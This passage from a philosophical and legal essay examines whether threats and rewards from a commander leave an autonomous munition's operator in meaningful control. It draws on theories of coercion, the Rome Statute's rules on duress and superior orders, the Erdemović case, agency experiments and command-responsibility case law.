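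Michael Gorr suggested using the recipient's preferences in every case, even when custom and morality agree. But a lazy worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on this view his employer would be coercing him by threatening to dismiss him. David Zimmerman proposed asking what would happen if the person making the proposal were not interfering in other ways. He imagines an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute man on an island and also stops anyone from building boats. The commander might likewise refuse all the operator's requests for a transfer, then offer her promotion as the only way out of a miserable post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably suggests that the coercion in such cases lies in cutting off the alternatives, and that the dispute over whether to call the offer coercive may be mostly verbal.

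A baseline helps us decide whether the commander has made the operator worse off or treated her unjustly, but not whether he can get her to do what he wants. An operator who badly wants a promotion may let doubtful attacks through whether she sees the promotion as a bonus or as something she is owed.

### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies openly on moral judgments. He developed his account from American law on matters such as contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures. In his view, a proposal coerces someone if it passes two tests:

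- **Wrongful proposal:** the person making it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refused, often by violating her rights.
- **No acceptable alternative:** she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The commander's threat is probably wrongful if he would remove the operator for aborting an attack that she had good reason to think unlawful. He would be punishing her for taking seriously the legal duty to cancel unlawful attacks. But if she ignored the video and aborted the attack out of boredom, he might be right to remove her. The threat covers both cases, so whether it is wrongful depends on how the force applies it.

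Whether she has an acceptable alternative depends on what giving in would involve. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though it doesn't follow that they may commit murder to avoid it. Losing a post is usually milder than a beating, and letting a munition strike what may be a vehicle full of civilians is much worse than signing a contract. By Wertheimer's tests, the commander has probably not coerced her, even if she lets the attack proceed entirely because of what he said.

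This result would be odd if Wertheimer were trying to measure control, but he is asking when a proposal should cancel the usual moral and legal effects of a person's act, for example by releasing her from a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that he allows different baselines for different questions. Whether someone may blame the operator is a separate question from whether the commander got what he wanted.

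Justified penalties are also a problem for tests like these. A just state violates no one's rights by threatening to imprison murderers, so William Edmundson, following Wertheimer's approach, concluded that law appears not to be coercive. By the same reasoning, a fair penalty for letting unlawful attacks proceed would not be coercive, even if every operator obeyed out of fear.

### The power to enforce

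Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, concentrates on the person who makes the threat, whereas Nozick and Wertheimer concentrate on the person who receives it. In his view, powerful people coerce someone when they create or exploit a large advantage in power and use it to constrain broadly what that person can do.

People can control what others do by force as well as by threat. Many philosophers since Nozick have said that police who handcuff a suspect are not coercing him, because something is being done to him and he isn't acting. But Anderson treats handcuffs and prison cells as central examples of coercion. Prisons use both walls and penalties for escape to keep people inside. Similarly, an armed force that disables the operator's abort button may be using the same power for the same purpose as one that threatens her with military detention.

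The main advantage of Anderson's account is that it explains why threats work. In one of his examples, a man demands $50 from a car owner and threatens to smash the car with a sledgehammer. Whether the threat works depends on whether the owner could lock the car in a garage, disarm the man, or retaliate, and on whether the police or the courts would step in. It also depends on what the man would lose by carrying out the threat once the owner has refused and there is nothing left to gain.

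The same questions apply to a commander who threatens to remove an operator if she aborts. She cannot hide an abort if her console records it, and she has little to retaliate with, though an appeals board might take her side. Removing her would leave the commander without a trained operator, perhaps in the middle of an operation, so a single angry officer might hesitate. But a force that makes such threats regularly has a reputation to protect, and its past removals make the next threat believable. Anderson says that bluffers, too, are believed because others have carried out similar threats.

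He also contrasts parking fines with the penalties that private associations impose. A parking fine may be small, but the state can keep raising the penalty until a persistent offender can do very little, whatever she wants. An association can usually do no more than expel a member, which matters only to people who want to belong. Losing a post is more like expulsion, because the threat won't deter an operator who would rather go home. If she works for a private contractor, dismissal may be the worst penalty her employer can impose. But a soldier who keeps disobeying may face detention, which would stop her whether she minded it or not.

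Anderson also holds that an official who does only what her institutional role dictates does not coerce anyone, although the state may coerce people through her office. So if the commander applies the force's rule as written, the force coerces the operator. If he instead uses his power over postings for his own ends, such as improving his unit's strike figures, he coerces her himself.

Threats can also work without anyone noticing them. Anderson observes that few people in developed Western countries smoke opium, and that most do not weigh the penalties, because the law has largely removed the option from their minds. After years under the commander's rule, operators might likewise stop considering the abort button in doubtful cases. They would feel no pressure, and none would be holding back to avoid a penalty, which Nozick requires for coercion. Anderson would still count the rule as coercive,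 and this seems right, since the rule has changed their behaviour more thoroughly than a threat they had to think about would.

But coercion in Anderson's sense need not change what any particular person does. He counts a law against murder as coercive even if the people who obey it would never have killed anyone and the rest ignore it. By the same reasoning, a force could coerce an operator who goes on aborting exactly as before, but it would be strange to say that the force controls those aborts. Anderson explains where the power to control people comes from, but we still have to ask whether that power changed what they did.

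### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of the republican theory of freedom, argues that people can control others without using force or making threats. On this theory, a person is free in a choice only to the extent that nobody else has unchecked power to interfere in it. Republicans call being subject to such power domination. A slave whose kindly master leaves him alone is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it.

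By Pettit's standard, a commander who can dismiss any operator on the spot, for any reason and without review, controls his operators' decisions to abort, even if he has announced no rule and never dismissed anyone. Each operator follows her own judgment only with his permission. A stricter commander might remove several operators a year under a published rule, with his decisions going to an independent panel. He would dominate his operators less even though he punished more of them, because the rule and the panel limit what he may do.

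Republicans also accept that interference need not be domination if the person affected controls it. Someone who wants to drink less might give a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and make him promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for the key tonight and he refuses, he is restricting her choice, but on her instructions. An operator who asked her commander to lock her out of the console after ten hours on duty would be in a similar position.

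Carter and Kramer disagree with Pettit about how unused power affects freedom. As Goldwater explains in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, they think a person's unfreedom depends on how likely interference is, while Pettit thinks it depends on her status, meaning whether she has the rights that protect her from domination. If the kindly commander is almost certain never to dismiss anyone, Carter and Kramer would say that his operators have lost hardly any freedom.

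A similar objection applies to control. Smith's sleeping driver could have controlled his vehicle but was not controlling it. Likewise, a commander who never thinks about the operator's aborts is not controlling them, even if he easily could.

Pettit's defenders can reply that people watch those who have power over them. An operator who knows that her commander could end her career may guess what he would like and do it without his asking. But she may guess wrongly. Suppose she lets doubtful attacks proceed because she thinks he wants results, when he would have praised her for stopping them. His power has changed what she does, but to the opposite of what he wants.

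To control an operator's act, a commander seems to need more than unchecked power over her. The act should also depend on what he wants, so that she would have aborted if he had wanted her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a current dispute over whether domination consists in having power or in exercising it. Pettit may well be right that the commander's unchecked power wrongs the operator even if he never uses it. That would be a good reason to limit his power, but it does not show that he controls what she does.

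### Can a reward control someone?

The offer of a promotion looks harmless by comparison. A Times Higher Education review, *Strings Attached*, sets out the usual defence of incentives, that they are voluntary trades. On this view, the operator is free to accept or refuse the offer.

The political scientist Ruth Grant rejects this defence. In *Strings Attached*, Grant (2012) treats incentives as a kind of power rather than a form of exchange. Like coercion and persuasion, they are a tool for getting other people to do what one wants. Someone who sees a promotion as power rather than a trade will not mainly ask whether both sides agreed to it, but will also ask what it does to the operator's character and to the culture of the force. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Grant questions whether constant incentives undermine "active, autonomous citizenship". A force that promotes people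 for completed missions might likewise produce operators who no longer ask whether a mission should go ahead.

There is a good case for counting rewards as control, because a promotion works through the operator's choice just as a threat does. The commander does not have to persuade her that the attack is right, and he could have promised the promotion for careful aborts if he had wanted more of them. The lawyer cannot redirect her this way. He can get her to stop an attack only by showing her that it is unlawful, so his influence depends on the facts and on her judgment of them.

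The argument against counting the offer of a promotion as control is that the operator can turn it down and be no worse off than before. Anderson adds that rewards sway only people who want them, whereas the power to stop someone works regardless of her motives. This distinguishes a promotion from a prison but not from dismissal, which also influences only people who care about the post. If the threat of dismissal can control an operator, it is hard to see why a sufficiently attractive promotion could not.

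Some philosophers go further and say that offers can coerce. On Joel Feinberg's account, whether a proposal coerces someone depends on how much pressure it puts on them, so a tempting enough offer coerces. But the account also implies that a threat to pat someone on the back coerces them if they dread being patted. Joan McGregor looks at bargaining power instead. On her view, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one who depends on it if the stronger party also influences whether the weaker one suffers a serious evil, such as losing her health or security. An operator might be in that position if her family would lose its housing and medical care without the promotion, but not if she could easily find similar work elsewhere.

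It is simpler to say that a reward can control an act without coercing anyone. Calling someone coerced usually implies that they have a complaint. An operator who gladly accepts a promotion in return for letting a munition strike a vehicle may have no complaint, but the people in the vehicle might.

### What the commander controls

These accounts give different answers about the commander because they were answers to different questions:

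| Account | The commander's hold over the operator | When it fails or does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheim | He makes her unfree to abort valid attacks, and controls her only if he changes what she does | She aborts anyway |
| Nozick | He coerces her whenever she holds back to keep her post | She doubts the threat, or does not mind leaving |
| Wertheimer | He coerces her only if removal would be wrongful and she could not reasonably refuse | The penalty is fair, or giving in would be worse than losing the post |
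| Anderson | The force coerces her through him, unless he abuses his office | The force cannot or will not enforce its rule |
| Pettit | He has control if he may remove her at will, even if he never does | Rules and reviews bind him |
| Grant | He also exercises power by promising promotion | She does not want it |

The best place to start in judging whether a commander controlled a particular act by an operator is Oppenheim's question of whether he changed what she did. The change must also be the one he was aiming for. The commander whose operator guessed his wishes wrongly changed what she did, but he didn't control it.

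A commander's threat can change an operator's decisions without always producing the result he wants, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that, without the threat, the operator would abort ten attacks in 100, six that would have hit tractors and four valid attacks on tanks that she misjudged. After the commander threatens to remove her for wrongful aborts, she aborts only three, two on tractors and one on a tank. The threat has changed her decision in seven cases. In three of these, the munition destroys a tank that she would have spared by mistake, as he wanted, but in the other four it hits a tractor.

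The commander did not want those four attacks, and his rule did not penalise stopping them. She let them proceed because she could not be sure how the review would judge her. Nozick raised questions like this about whether someone who coerces a person out of one act also coerces her out of related acts, but he did not pursue them. Whatever the answer, the commander influenced seven decisions and got what he wanted in three.

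Promotion for completing the mission would probably have the same fault, because it also rewards her for letting attacks proceed, whatever they hit. If the commander wants tanks destroyed and tractors spared, he has to penalise both kinds of mistake, or reward her for getting both right. Her decisions might then follow his wishes much more closely, but only because she looks at each vehicle and judges what it is, which he is not there to do.

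## Does an operator who acts under threat still control the weapon?

A commander who frightens an operator into letting attacks proceed may control some of her decisions, but the operator is still the one who watches the vehicle and can reach the abort button. Whether she still controls the munition depends on what control requires and how severe the threat is.

To isolate the effect of the threat, suppose the operator has live video, good training and a working abort button. The munition has selected a vehicle, and the video shows what is probably a tractor with a driver. In one version, she lets the attack proceed because her force removes operators who abort attacks that a review later judges valid. In the other, the commander has told her that a guard behind her will shoot her if she aborts any attack.

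### Applying the standards

The people who proposed the main standards of control did not discuss these two cases, so every verdict in the table is an inference from the conditions they set.

| Standard | Fear of losing her post | Threat of death |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36: information | Met by the operator | Met by the operator |
| Article 36: positive action | Not met by her; at most by the commander, at launch | The same |
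| Article 36: accountability | Met by the operator and the commander | Met by the commander; doubtful for her |
| Power to stop an attack | Met by the operator | Met by the operator, but probably only once |
| Limits set before launch | Met by the commander, unless he relied on her aborts | The same |
| Tracking | Met if she would still abort for a strong reason | Probably not met through her |
| Tracing | Met by the operator, and by the commander if he understands the munition | Met by the commander on the same condition; doubtful for her |
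| Freedom to refrain | Met, but weakened | Met in name only |

A threatened operator has the same information on her screen as any other, but she may stop studying the video if she has already decided never to abort. The munition attacks if she does nothing, so she fails the requirement of positive action even without a threat. Making the munition wait for her approval would not protect against threats, because a frightened operator could approve every target.

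The operator can stop an attack whether the penalty is being shot or being removed from her post. But if the guard shoots her, nobody is at the console for the rest of the hour, and the munition continues its search unsupervised. If the force removes her instead, it can replace her, although her replacement will know why she was removed.

A commander's threat may increase the risk of wrongful attacks even though his limits on area and time stay the same. Suppose that the munition would make an average of 0.1 wrongful attacks per launch if nobody stopped it, and that an unafraid operator catches six in ten of them. The commander can then expect 0.04 wrongful attacks per launch. If she catches only two in ten because of his threat, he can expect 0.08. A commander who chose the search area on the assumption that she would catch most mistakes has then doubled the risk.

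Tracking requires responsiveness to the relevant human reasons, and a threat doesn't necessarily remove that responsiveness. An operator who fears losing her post may let the weapon hit what is probably a tractor but still abort the strike for a school bus. She needs a stronger reason to abort than she did before the threat, but she still responds to reasons. An operator threatened with death might not abort for any reason.

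Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a weapon to track the reasons of someone other than its operator. If a commander who threatens the operator wants everything the software selects destroyed, the system may therefore track the commander's reasons very well. But if he wants tractors spared, his threat defeats his purpose, because the operator is the only person who could spare them and no longer dares to.

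The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. An operator who fears losing her post meets this condition. An operator who fears death understands the weapon just as well, but she may reasonably think that nobody could fairly blame her. If the commander who threatened her does not understand how the software fails, perhaps nobody meets the condition.

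The freedom to refrain from a lawful attack is the hardest to judge. Shany and Shereshevsky think a soldier keeps it despite the pressures of military life, but they also value a person's ability to hope to be spared when under attack. A tank crew has some grounds for hope if the operator risks only her post by sparing them, but almost none if she would lose her life.

### When does a threat remove responsibility?

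The two verdicts of "doubtful" in the table depend on whether a threat of death makes the operator any less responsible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1988, first published in 1973) begins with a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may reject the confession as coerced, but the accomplices he betrayed may still think he ought to have taken the beating. People therefore sometimes call an act coerced without excusing the person who did it.

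Frankfurt reserves the word for cases in which the threat does remove responsibility. According to the ethics handout on Frankfurt, he says that someone who hands over his wallet because a beating would be worse has acted under duress, but has still made a choice and is responsible for it. Coercion requires more:

1. The threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty that the person cannot prevent from determining what he does, whether or not he thinks it reasonable to give in.
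2. He does not want that desire to move him.

Frankfurt describes a man with a pathological terror of bees. Someone threatens him with a sting unless he performs a certain action. The man may know that accepting the sting would be more reasonable, yet be unable to choose it.

By this test, the operator who fears losing her job is almost certainly responsible, because she has weighed her career against a tractor driver's life and chosen her career. Whether the operator threatened with death is responsible depends on how the threat affects her. If she calmly decides that her own life matters more to her than the driver's, she has acted under duress and is responsible. If she is desperate to save the driver but terror prevents her from moving her hand, Frankfurt would say that she was coerced and is not responsible.

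The test depends so much on what happens inside the person that the source of the danger makes no difference. Frankfurt imagines a man at a fork in the road. In one case, someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left. In the other, natural conditions will. If the man goes right because of an irresistible desire to live, Frankfurt thinks he is equally free or unfree in both cases. In *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress*, Bagnoli (2018) argues instead that coercion by threat is more than psychological inducement, and that its wrongs lie in the relation the coercer establishes with the person he coerces.

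Frankfurt may be right about the operator's state of mind, since terror can paralyse her whatever causes it. But the source of the terror matters for everyone else because a commander, unlike loose snow, can withdraw his threat and be blamed for making it.

Few philosophers accept that a threat must overwhelm the will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many people who give in to threats remain calm and rational, and it would be harsh to hold them all fully responsible. The encyclopedia suggests that most of them need a justification instead of an excuse. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but claims that they could not help it or did not intend it. Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was permissible, or even required, in the circumstances.

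It is hard to find a principle for when giving in to a threat is justified. A principle of choosing the lesser evil would excuse someone who injures another person to avoid being killed, but not someone who kills to avoid an injury. However, it would also permit taking a stranger's spare kidney to save a life, since losing a kidney is a lesser evil than dying, and nobody may do that. Another possible principle is to excuse people who act under enough pressure, but love and the prospect of wealth can also exert enormous pressure, and few people would accept either as a reason for harming someone. An operator threatened with death therefore has a much better case than one threatened with removal, but no simple formula can determine how strong that case is.

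### Able to stop the attack, but not to blame

Whatever the right principle about acting under threat is, it concerns blame, and an operator can escape blame without losing control. Suppose she lets a munition hit a tractor because a guard would have killed her if she had stopped it. Many people would forgive her, but she could have saved the driver by pressing a button, so she controlled whether the attack happened.

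But if the guard stands close enough to pull the operator away before she can press the abort button, she has lost the power to stop the attack, whether she struggles or sits still. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which a patron walks out of a bar because the bouncer could carry her out anyway, so her decision makes no difference to the outcome.

A person can also be responsible for an attack without having control at the moment it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with a system that steers them away from collisions. A pilot should check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. An operator arguably has a similar duty. She is partly responsible for being in that position if, when she accepted the job, she knew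 about the removal rule and knew that she would never dare to abort, but not if her force revealed the rule only after launch.

In a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says that all of them will be shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain because he made the threat. This is plausible, but Jim still decides which prisoner dies. So even if the person who makes a threat bears all the blame, the person threatened may still have control. The munition's operator is also in a weaker moral position than Jim, because she gives in to save herself, while he gives in to save the other prisoners.

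### Superior orders and duress in law

International criminal law treats an order and a threat as separate defences. Both appear in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under article 33, an order from a superior does not relieve someone of responsibility unless three conditions all hold:

- The person had a legal obligation to obey.
- The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
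- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence of superior orders matters only for war crimes. An operator who can see children climbing out of a school bus could not rely on an order not to abort the attack. She might have a defence if her superiors had told her, wrongly but believably, that the vehicle on the screen was an armoured personnel carrier.

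Duress under Article 31(1)(d) requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the person or to someone else. The person must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she wants to avoid. The threat of losing a post is not enough, so if the first operator's failure to abort was a crime, she has no defence of duress. The guard's threat is serious enough. If the operator under that threat lets one tractor driver die to save her own life, she arguably does not cause a greater harm, but she would if she let the munition hit a full bus.

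Two years before the treaty adopted those words, a young soldier named Dražen Erdemović told the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that he had killed to stay alive. His Bosnian Serb unit shot about 1,200 Muslim men at a farm near Pilica in July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica. He estimated that he had killed about 70 of them. He said that when he objected, his superiors told him he could line up with the victims and die too. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and the tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison.

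In October 1997 the tribunal's appeals judges decided by three votes to two that duress can reduce the sentence of a soldier who kills innocent people but is not a complete defence. Judges McDonald and Vohrah, in the majority, found no customary rule and no agreement among national legal systems. They therefore relied on the purpose of humanitarian law, which is to protect the innocent, and on the need to give soldiers clear guidance. They also thought the law could expect more resistance from soldiers than from civilians, because soldiers accept the risk of death as part of their work.

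Judge Cassese dissented. He too found no special rule for killing, so he thought the general rules on duress applied, under strict conditions. The threat must be immediate, and the accused must have no other way to avoid it. He must not have put himself in that position, and the harm he does must not be out of proportion to the harm he avoids. Someone who kills innocent people will rarely meet the last condition. But Cassese thought he might meet it if the victims would have died whatever he did, because the law should not require people to sacrifice their lives when doing so would save nobody. Judge Stephen, who also dissented, made a similar point about cases where the accused cannot save the victims.

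The court also set aside the guilty plea because Erdemović had not understood its consequences. He pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and received a five-year sentence in 1998.

Besides protecting victims, the majority's view may discourage threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that rules about responsibility affect whether threats work. If giving in is a defence, people have more reason to give in, and threatening them becomes more useful. A commander may find his operators harder to frighten if they will go to prison for obeying him. But this deterrent is weak when the alternative to prison is immediate death. The Rome Statute does not exclude killing from the defence of duress, so on this point it is closer to the dissent.

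Cassese's reasoning has the awkward consequence that the munition operator's power to stop the attack makes her excuse weaker than Erdemović's. Refusing would probably have cost Erdemović his life without saving anyone, because others would have shot the same men. If the operator presses the abort button, the tractor driver lives, at least for now. If the guard could override her abort, she would have less control and therefore a better excuse, because her position would be more like Erdemović's.

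### Feeling less in control

People who obey orders often say that they did not feel responsible, and some experimental evidence suggests that they mean it. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Volunteers took turns harming each other by pressing a key that caused either physical pain or a loss of money. Sometimes they chose freely whether to inflict the harm, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do.

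Asking people whether they felt responsible would invite excuses, so the experiments used an indirect measure. A tone followed each key press, and the volunteers estimated the delay between the two. People tend to perceive a shorter delay after a voluntary action than after an involuntary movement, an effect psychologists call temporal binding. Volunteers who acted on orders reported longer delays than those who chose the same harm freely. Caspar and colleagues concluded that following orders made an action feel more like a passive movement. Discover's *Milgram Revisited* reported that brain recordings also suggested people following orders processed the results of their actions less.

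Later experiments support the basic result. In the original design, each volunteer both inflicted and suffered harm, so revenge or fair play might have affected the outcome. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* removed that possibility by keeping the same victim throughout, and volunteers still perceived longer delays under orders. For *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, researchers scanned people who could give another participant a mildly painful shock for money, to examine why some kept more of their sense of agency than others when following instructions.

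Caspar and other colleagues also tested military cadets and privates in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (2020). Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to reduce people's sense of agency even when they chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger sense of agency. The study compared different groups rather than following the same people through training, so the officers may have differed from the others before they joined.

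This evidence is a poor guide to how much control people have. The volunteers who followed instructions could have refused, and their hands worked the keys as well as before. Their longer estimates of the delay show that the action felt different, but not that they were less able to do something else. People can also feel more control than they have. An operator who presses a disconnected abort button just as the munition happens to malfunction may feel fully in control.

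*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) provides an even better reason for caution. The study added a volunteer who gave the orders. The sense of agency was lower in people who received orders, but people also had a lower sense of agency when they gave orders than when they delivered the shocks themselves. If a lower sense of agency meant less control, control over the shock would have fallen for both people, even though one had decided on it and the other had delivered it.

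The experiments also provide little evidence about threats, because the "coercion" in them was an instruction from an experimenter. Participants did not risk losing their jobs or their lives. A real threat might have a larger effect, or it might make people more aware of what they are choosing.

A weaker feeling of agency could still matter for control in the long run. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not regard its actions as their own. An operator who feels like part of the machine may also pay less attention to what the weapon hits.

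Costandi reports that the researchers concluded from their results that the law should focus more on people who give orders. This may be good policy, but it does not follow from results about the timing of a tone. Haggard, one of the researchers, told Discover that society has to choose its rules through law, though those rules should fit what people are capable of.

### Does military discipline rule out control?

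Armed forces punish people who disobey lawful orders, desert or fall asleep on watch. If an operator controls a weapon only when nobody is pressuring her, it seems no soldier has ever controlled one. A standard that rules out every rifle along with the munition would be useless for deciding which autonomous weapons are acceptable.

The objection succeeds against any standard that requires a choice free of all pressure, but most of the standards in the table don't require that. They require that a person has the information, can stop the attack and responds to strong reasons. A soldier who would be punished for sleeping on watch can meet all three requirements, and the threat probably helps her meet them by keeping her awake.

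So the answer depends on which behaviour the penalty discourages. The philosopher Craig Carr, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, gives the example of a coach who threatens to take a player out of the game for not following the game plan. Carr thinks this threat does not reduce the player's freedom, because the conventions of the sport allow it. Much military discipline is similar, since soldiers and officers know their roles and an army could not function if everyone ignored the plan.

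But convention is not a reliable guide to which threats are harmless. Armies have at times shot their own soldiers for cowardice, and a force could make the guard behind the operator standard procedure, but she would still be unable to spare a tractor. A better test is whether a penalty stops her from acting on the facts that should decide the attack. A rule against aborting out of boredom need not do this, but a rule that makes her afraid to abort whenever she is in doubt does, even if it was meant only to prevent careless aborts.

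A force can test whether the threat of punishment impairs operators' control by planting false targets in exercises and comparing operators who face the usual penalties with operators who face no penalties. If both groups stop the same wrongful attacks, discipline has not impaired their control in those situations. If the threatened group stops far fewer, its operators may still have the power to stop attacks, but their commander can no longer count on them to use it. No force could fairly test the threat of death in this way, but such a test is hardly necessary.

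The freedom to refrain is more vulnerable to the objection, because it includes sparing lawful targets that the operator has orders to attack. To protect this freedom, a force would have to exempt aborts from ordinary discipline, so that an operator could stop an attack without explaining herself. This would be possible for a munition that hunts vehicles, since the commander could send another one later. It would be much harder to accept on a ship, where one unexplained abort could let through a missile that kills the crew.

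## Does the law treat the power to punish as control?

Armed forces are unlikely to stop disciplining operators, and international criminal law gives commanders a reason to keep the power to do so. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can go to prison for crimes he neither committed nor ordered if he had "effective control" over the people who committed them and failed to prevent or punish the crimes. Courts define effective control partly as the ability to punish, so a commander's power to remove an operator from her post is evidence that he controls her. That power is weaker evidence than the definition suggests, and it concerns control over the operator, not over the munition.

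### Guilty of failing to act

War crimes tribunals developed the doctrine after the Second World War, according to Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. Article 28 of the Rome Statute now makes a military commander responsible if:

1. He had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.
2. He knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
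3. He failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The article also says that the crimes must result from his failure to exercise control properly.

Suppose some operators of the armoured-vehicle munition deliberately let it strike tractors because they think the farmers are feeding the enemy. Their commander didn't order the attacks, but he has read reports of two of them and done nothing. If the operators then carry out a third, he may be guilty of it. If he had never asked for any reports, the Yugoslavia tribunal would have required proof that he had access to information that should have put him on notice. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter because it requires him to seek out such information.

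Punishment matters to the doctrine partly because it affects whether subordinates commit more crimes. IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, a collection of extracts from Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunal judgments, quotes a 2008 appeal judgment in the case of the Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović. The judges said that subordinates are likely to take a superior's failure to punish a known crime as acceptance, if not encouragement, which increases the risk of new crimes.

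### The test from Čelebići

The usual definition of effective control comes from a case about Čelebići, a camp where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. One of the accused, Zejnil Delalić, had allegedly coordinated forces in the area. According to a summary by the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY), the trial judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards.

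The prosecution argued on appeal that substantial influence over the perpetrators was enough for a conviction. The appeals judges rejected this argument in February 2001 (IRMCT, *Effective control v. substantial influence*). They required "a material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct, however that control is exercised", meaning that the superior could actually have prevented or punished the crimes. A court may presume that someone with legal authority has effective control, but the prosecution must prove it if the accused disputes it. Someone with no official title can also have effective control.

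Two later cases show how much influence a person can have without meeting this test. The Bosnian Croat politician Dario Kordić had "tremendous influence and power" and sometimes gave military orders, according to trial findings quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which supports the prosecution of war crimes. The judges still found that he lacked effective control. Ephrem Setako, a lieutenant colonel in the Rwandan army, ordered killings that others carried out. Ordering a crime is a separate ground of guilt, but the appeals judges said in 2011 that it was not sufficient to show he had effective control over the killers.

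Setako got people to do exactly what he wanted, so by Oppenheim's standard he controlled what they did. By contrast, the commander who ignores attacks on tractors may have effective control over his operators even though they are doing something he never wanted. Effective control is therefore a power that a superior has over people, whether or not he uses it, and having it does not show that he controlled any particular act.

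### Is the power to punish enough?

The cases in IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control* suggest that the ability to prevent or punish crimes is not sufficient, although "prevent or punish" could mean that either ability is. In the 2007 appeal of Sefer Halilović, another Bosnian general, the judges gave the example of a police officer, who may be able to prevent and punish crimes in his district. This does not make him the superior of every criminal there, because they are not his subordinates.

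A commander who takes over a unit after a crime is another example. He may have full power to punish the culprits, but the tribunals have held that he is not responsible for failing to do so, because he did not control them when they committed the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias think he should be responsible, since otherwise a crime can go unpunished just because the unit changed commanders. This is a good reason to give him a duty to punish, but it doesn't show that he controlled the culprits at the time of the crime.

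Courts have considered several kinds of evidence of control together, including whether the superior could give orders, whether people obeyed them, and whether he could promote, remove or discipline anyone. Grégoire Ndahimana, a Rwandan mayor, had legal authority to discipline the local police, and this counted for more in his case because he had used it and the police obeyed him. The judges also relied on evidence that he demoted one brigadier and promoted other officers, and that policemen obeyed when he told them to protect refugees.

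Disobedience counts against control, though not always decisively. In Hadžihasanović's case, the judges said that a superior who has to use force against his own subordinates may still have effective control over them, and that using force may even demonstrate it. They mentioned Vahid Karavelić, a corps commander who attacked some of his own troops in 1993 after they got out of hand. Hadžihasanović's corps had fought alongside a detachment of foreign volunteers and benefited from its help, but the judges held that this did not prove he controlled the detachment, even though nobody else seemed to control it.

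The Case Matrix Network's guide to evidence lists the power to remove subordinates from their posts as evidence of an ability to punish, so it is directly relevant to the munition's operator. Her immediate commander probably has effective control over her if he can also give her orders that she follows. The official in another country who wrote the removal rule probably does not, unless he too has authority over her. He may have influenced every decision she makes, but the judges in the Čelebići appeal did not accept the prosecution's argument that substantial influence was enough.

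### What the Bemba appeal changed

In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent the militia he led to fight in the Central African Republic. In 2016 judges at the International Criminal Court convicted him as a commander for murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops. The court's appeals judges acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two.

The Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber* gives the majority's two reasons for acquitting Bemba. The trial judges had convicted him of some acts outside the charges, and they had made serious errors in deciding whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. The majority thought they had paid too little attention to how hard it is to investigate and prosecute troops in a foreign country from a distance. The two dissenting judges would have confirmed the conviction (ICC, 2018).

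The appeal did not change the definition of effective control, but it changed how judges assess a commander's use of that control. The majority said, in a passage quoted in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), that a commander's measures "cannot be faulted merely because of shortfalls in their execution". If he sets up an independent inquiry, for example, he has to leave it free to do its work. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that shortcomings count against him if they were serious, he knew about them, and he had both the practical ability and the authority to correct them.

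Amnesty International warned in *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* that distinguishing commanders by location would help distant ones shirk their duties. It added that the trial judges had considered Bemba's distance from his troops. Amnesty's worry is especially relevant to remotely operated weapons, since their commanders may never be near the fighting. But such a commander may receive live video and every operator's abort record, and could dismiss someone the same day. Distance should excuse him only to the extent that it prevents him from finding out or acting.

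The judges also disagreed about whether the commander's failure had to have caused the crimes. Two of the majority saw no need to show that it had, while the dissenters asked whether there was a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes. If causation is unnecessary, a commander could be convicted even though no threat of punishment would have changed what his troops did. Buchan and Tsagourias accept something close to this, because they think the commander's crime is neglecting his own duty.

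### When a state pays and supplies the fighters

International courts have also had to decide when a state controls an armed group. The state's influence may consist of money and weapons. Smith notes that the International Court of Justice and the Yugoslavia tribunal disagreed about the test for control.

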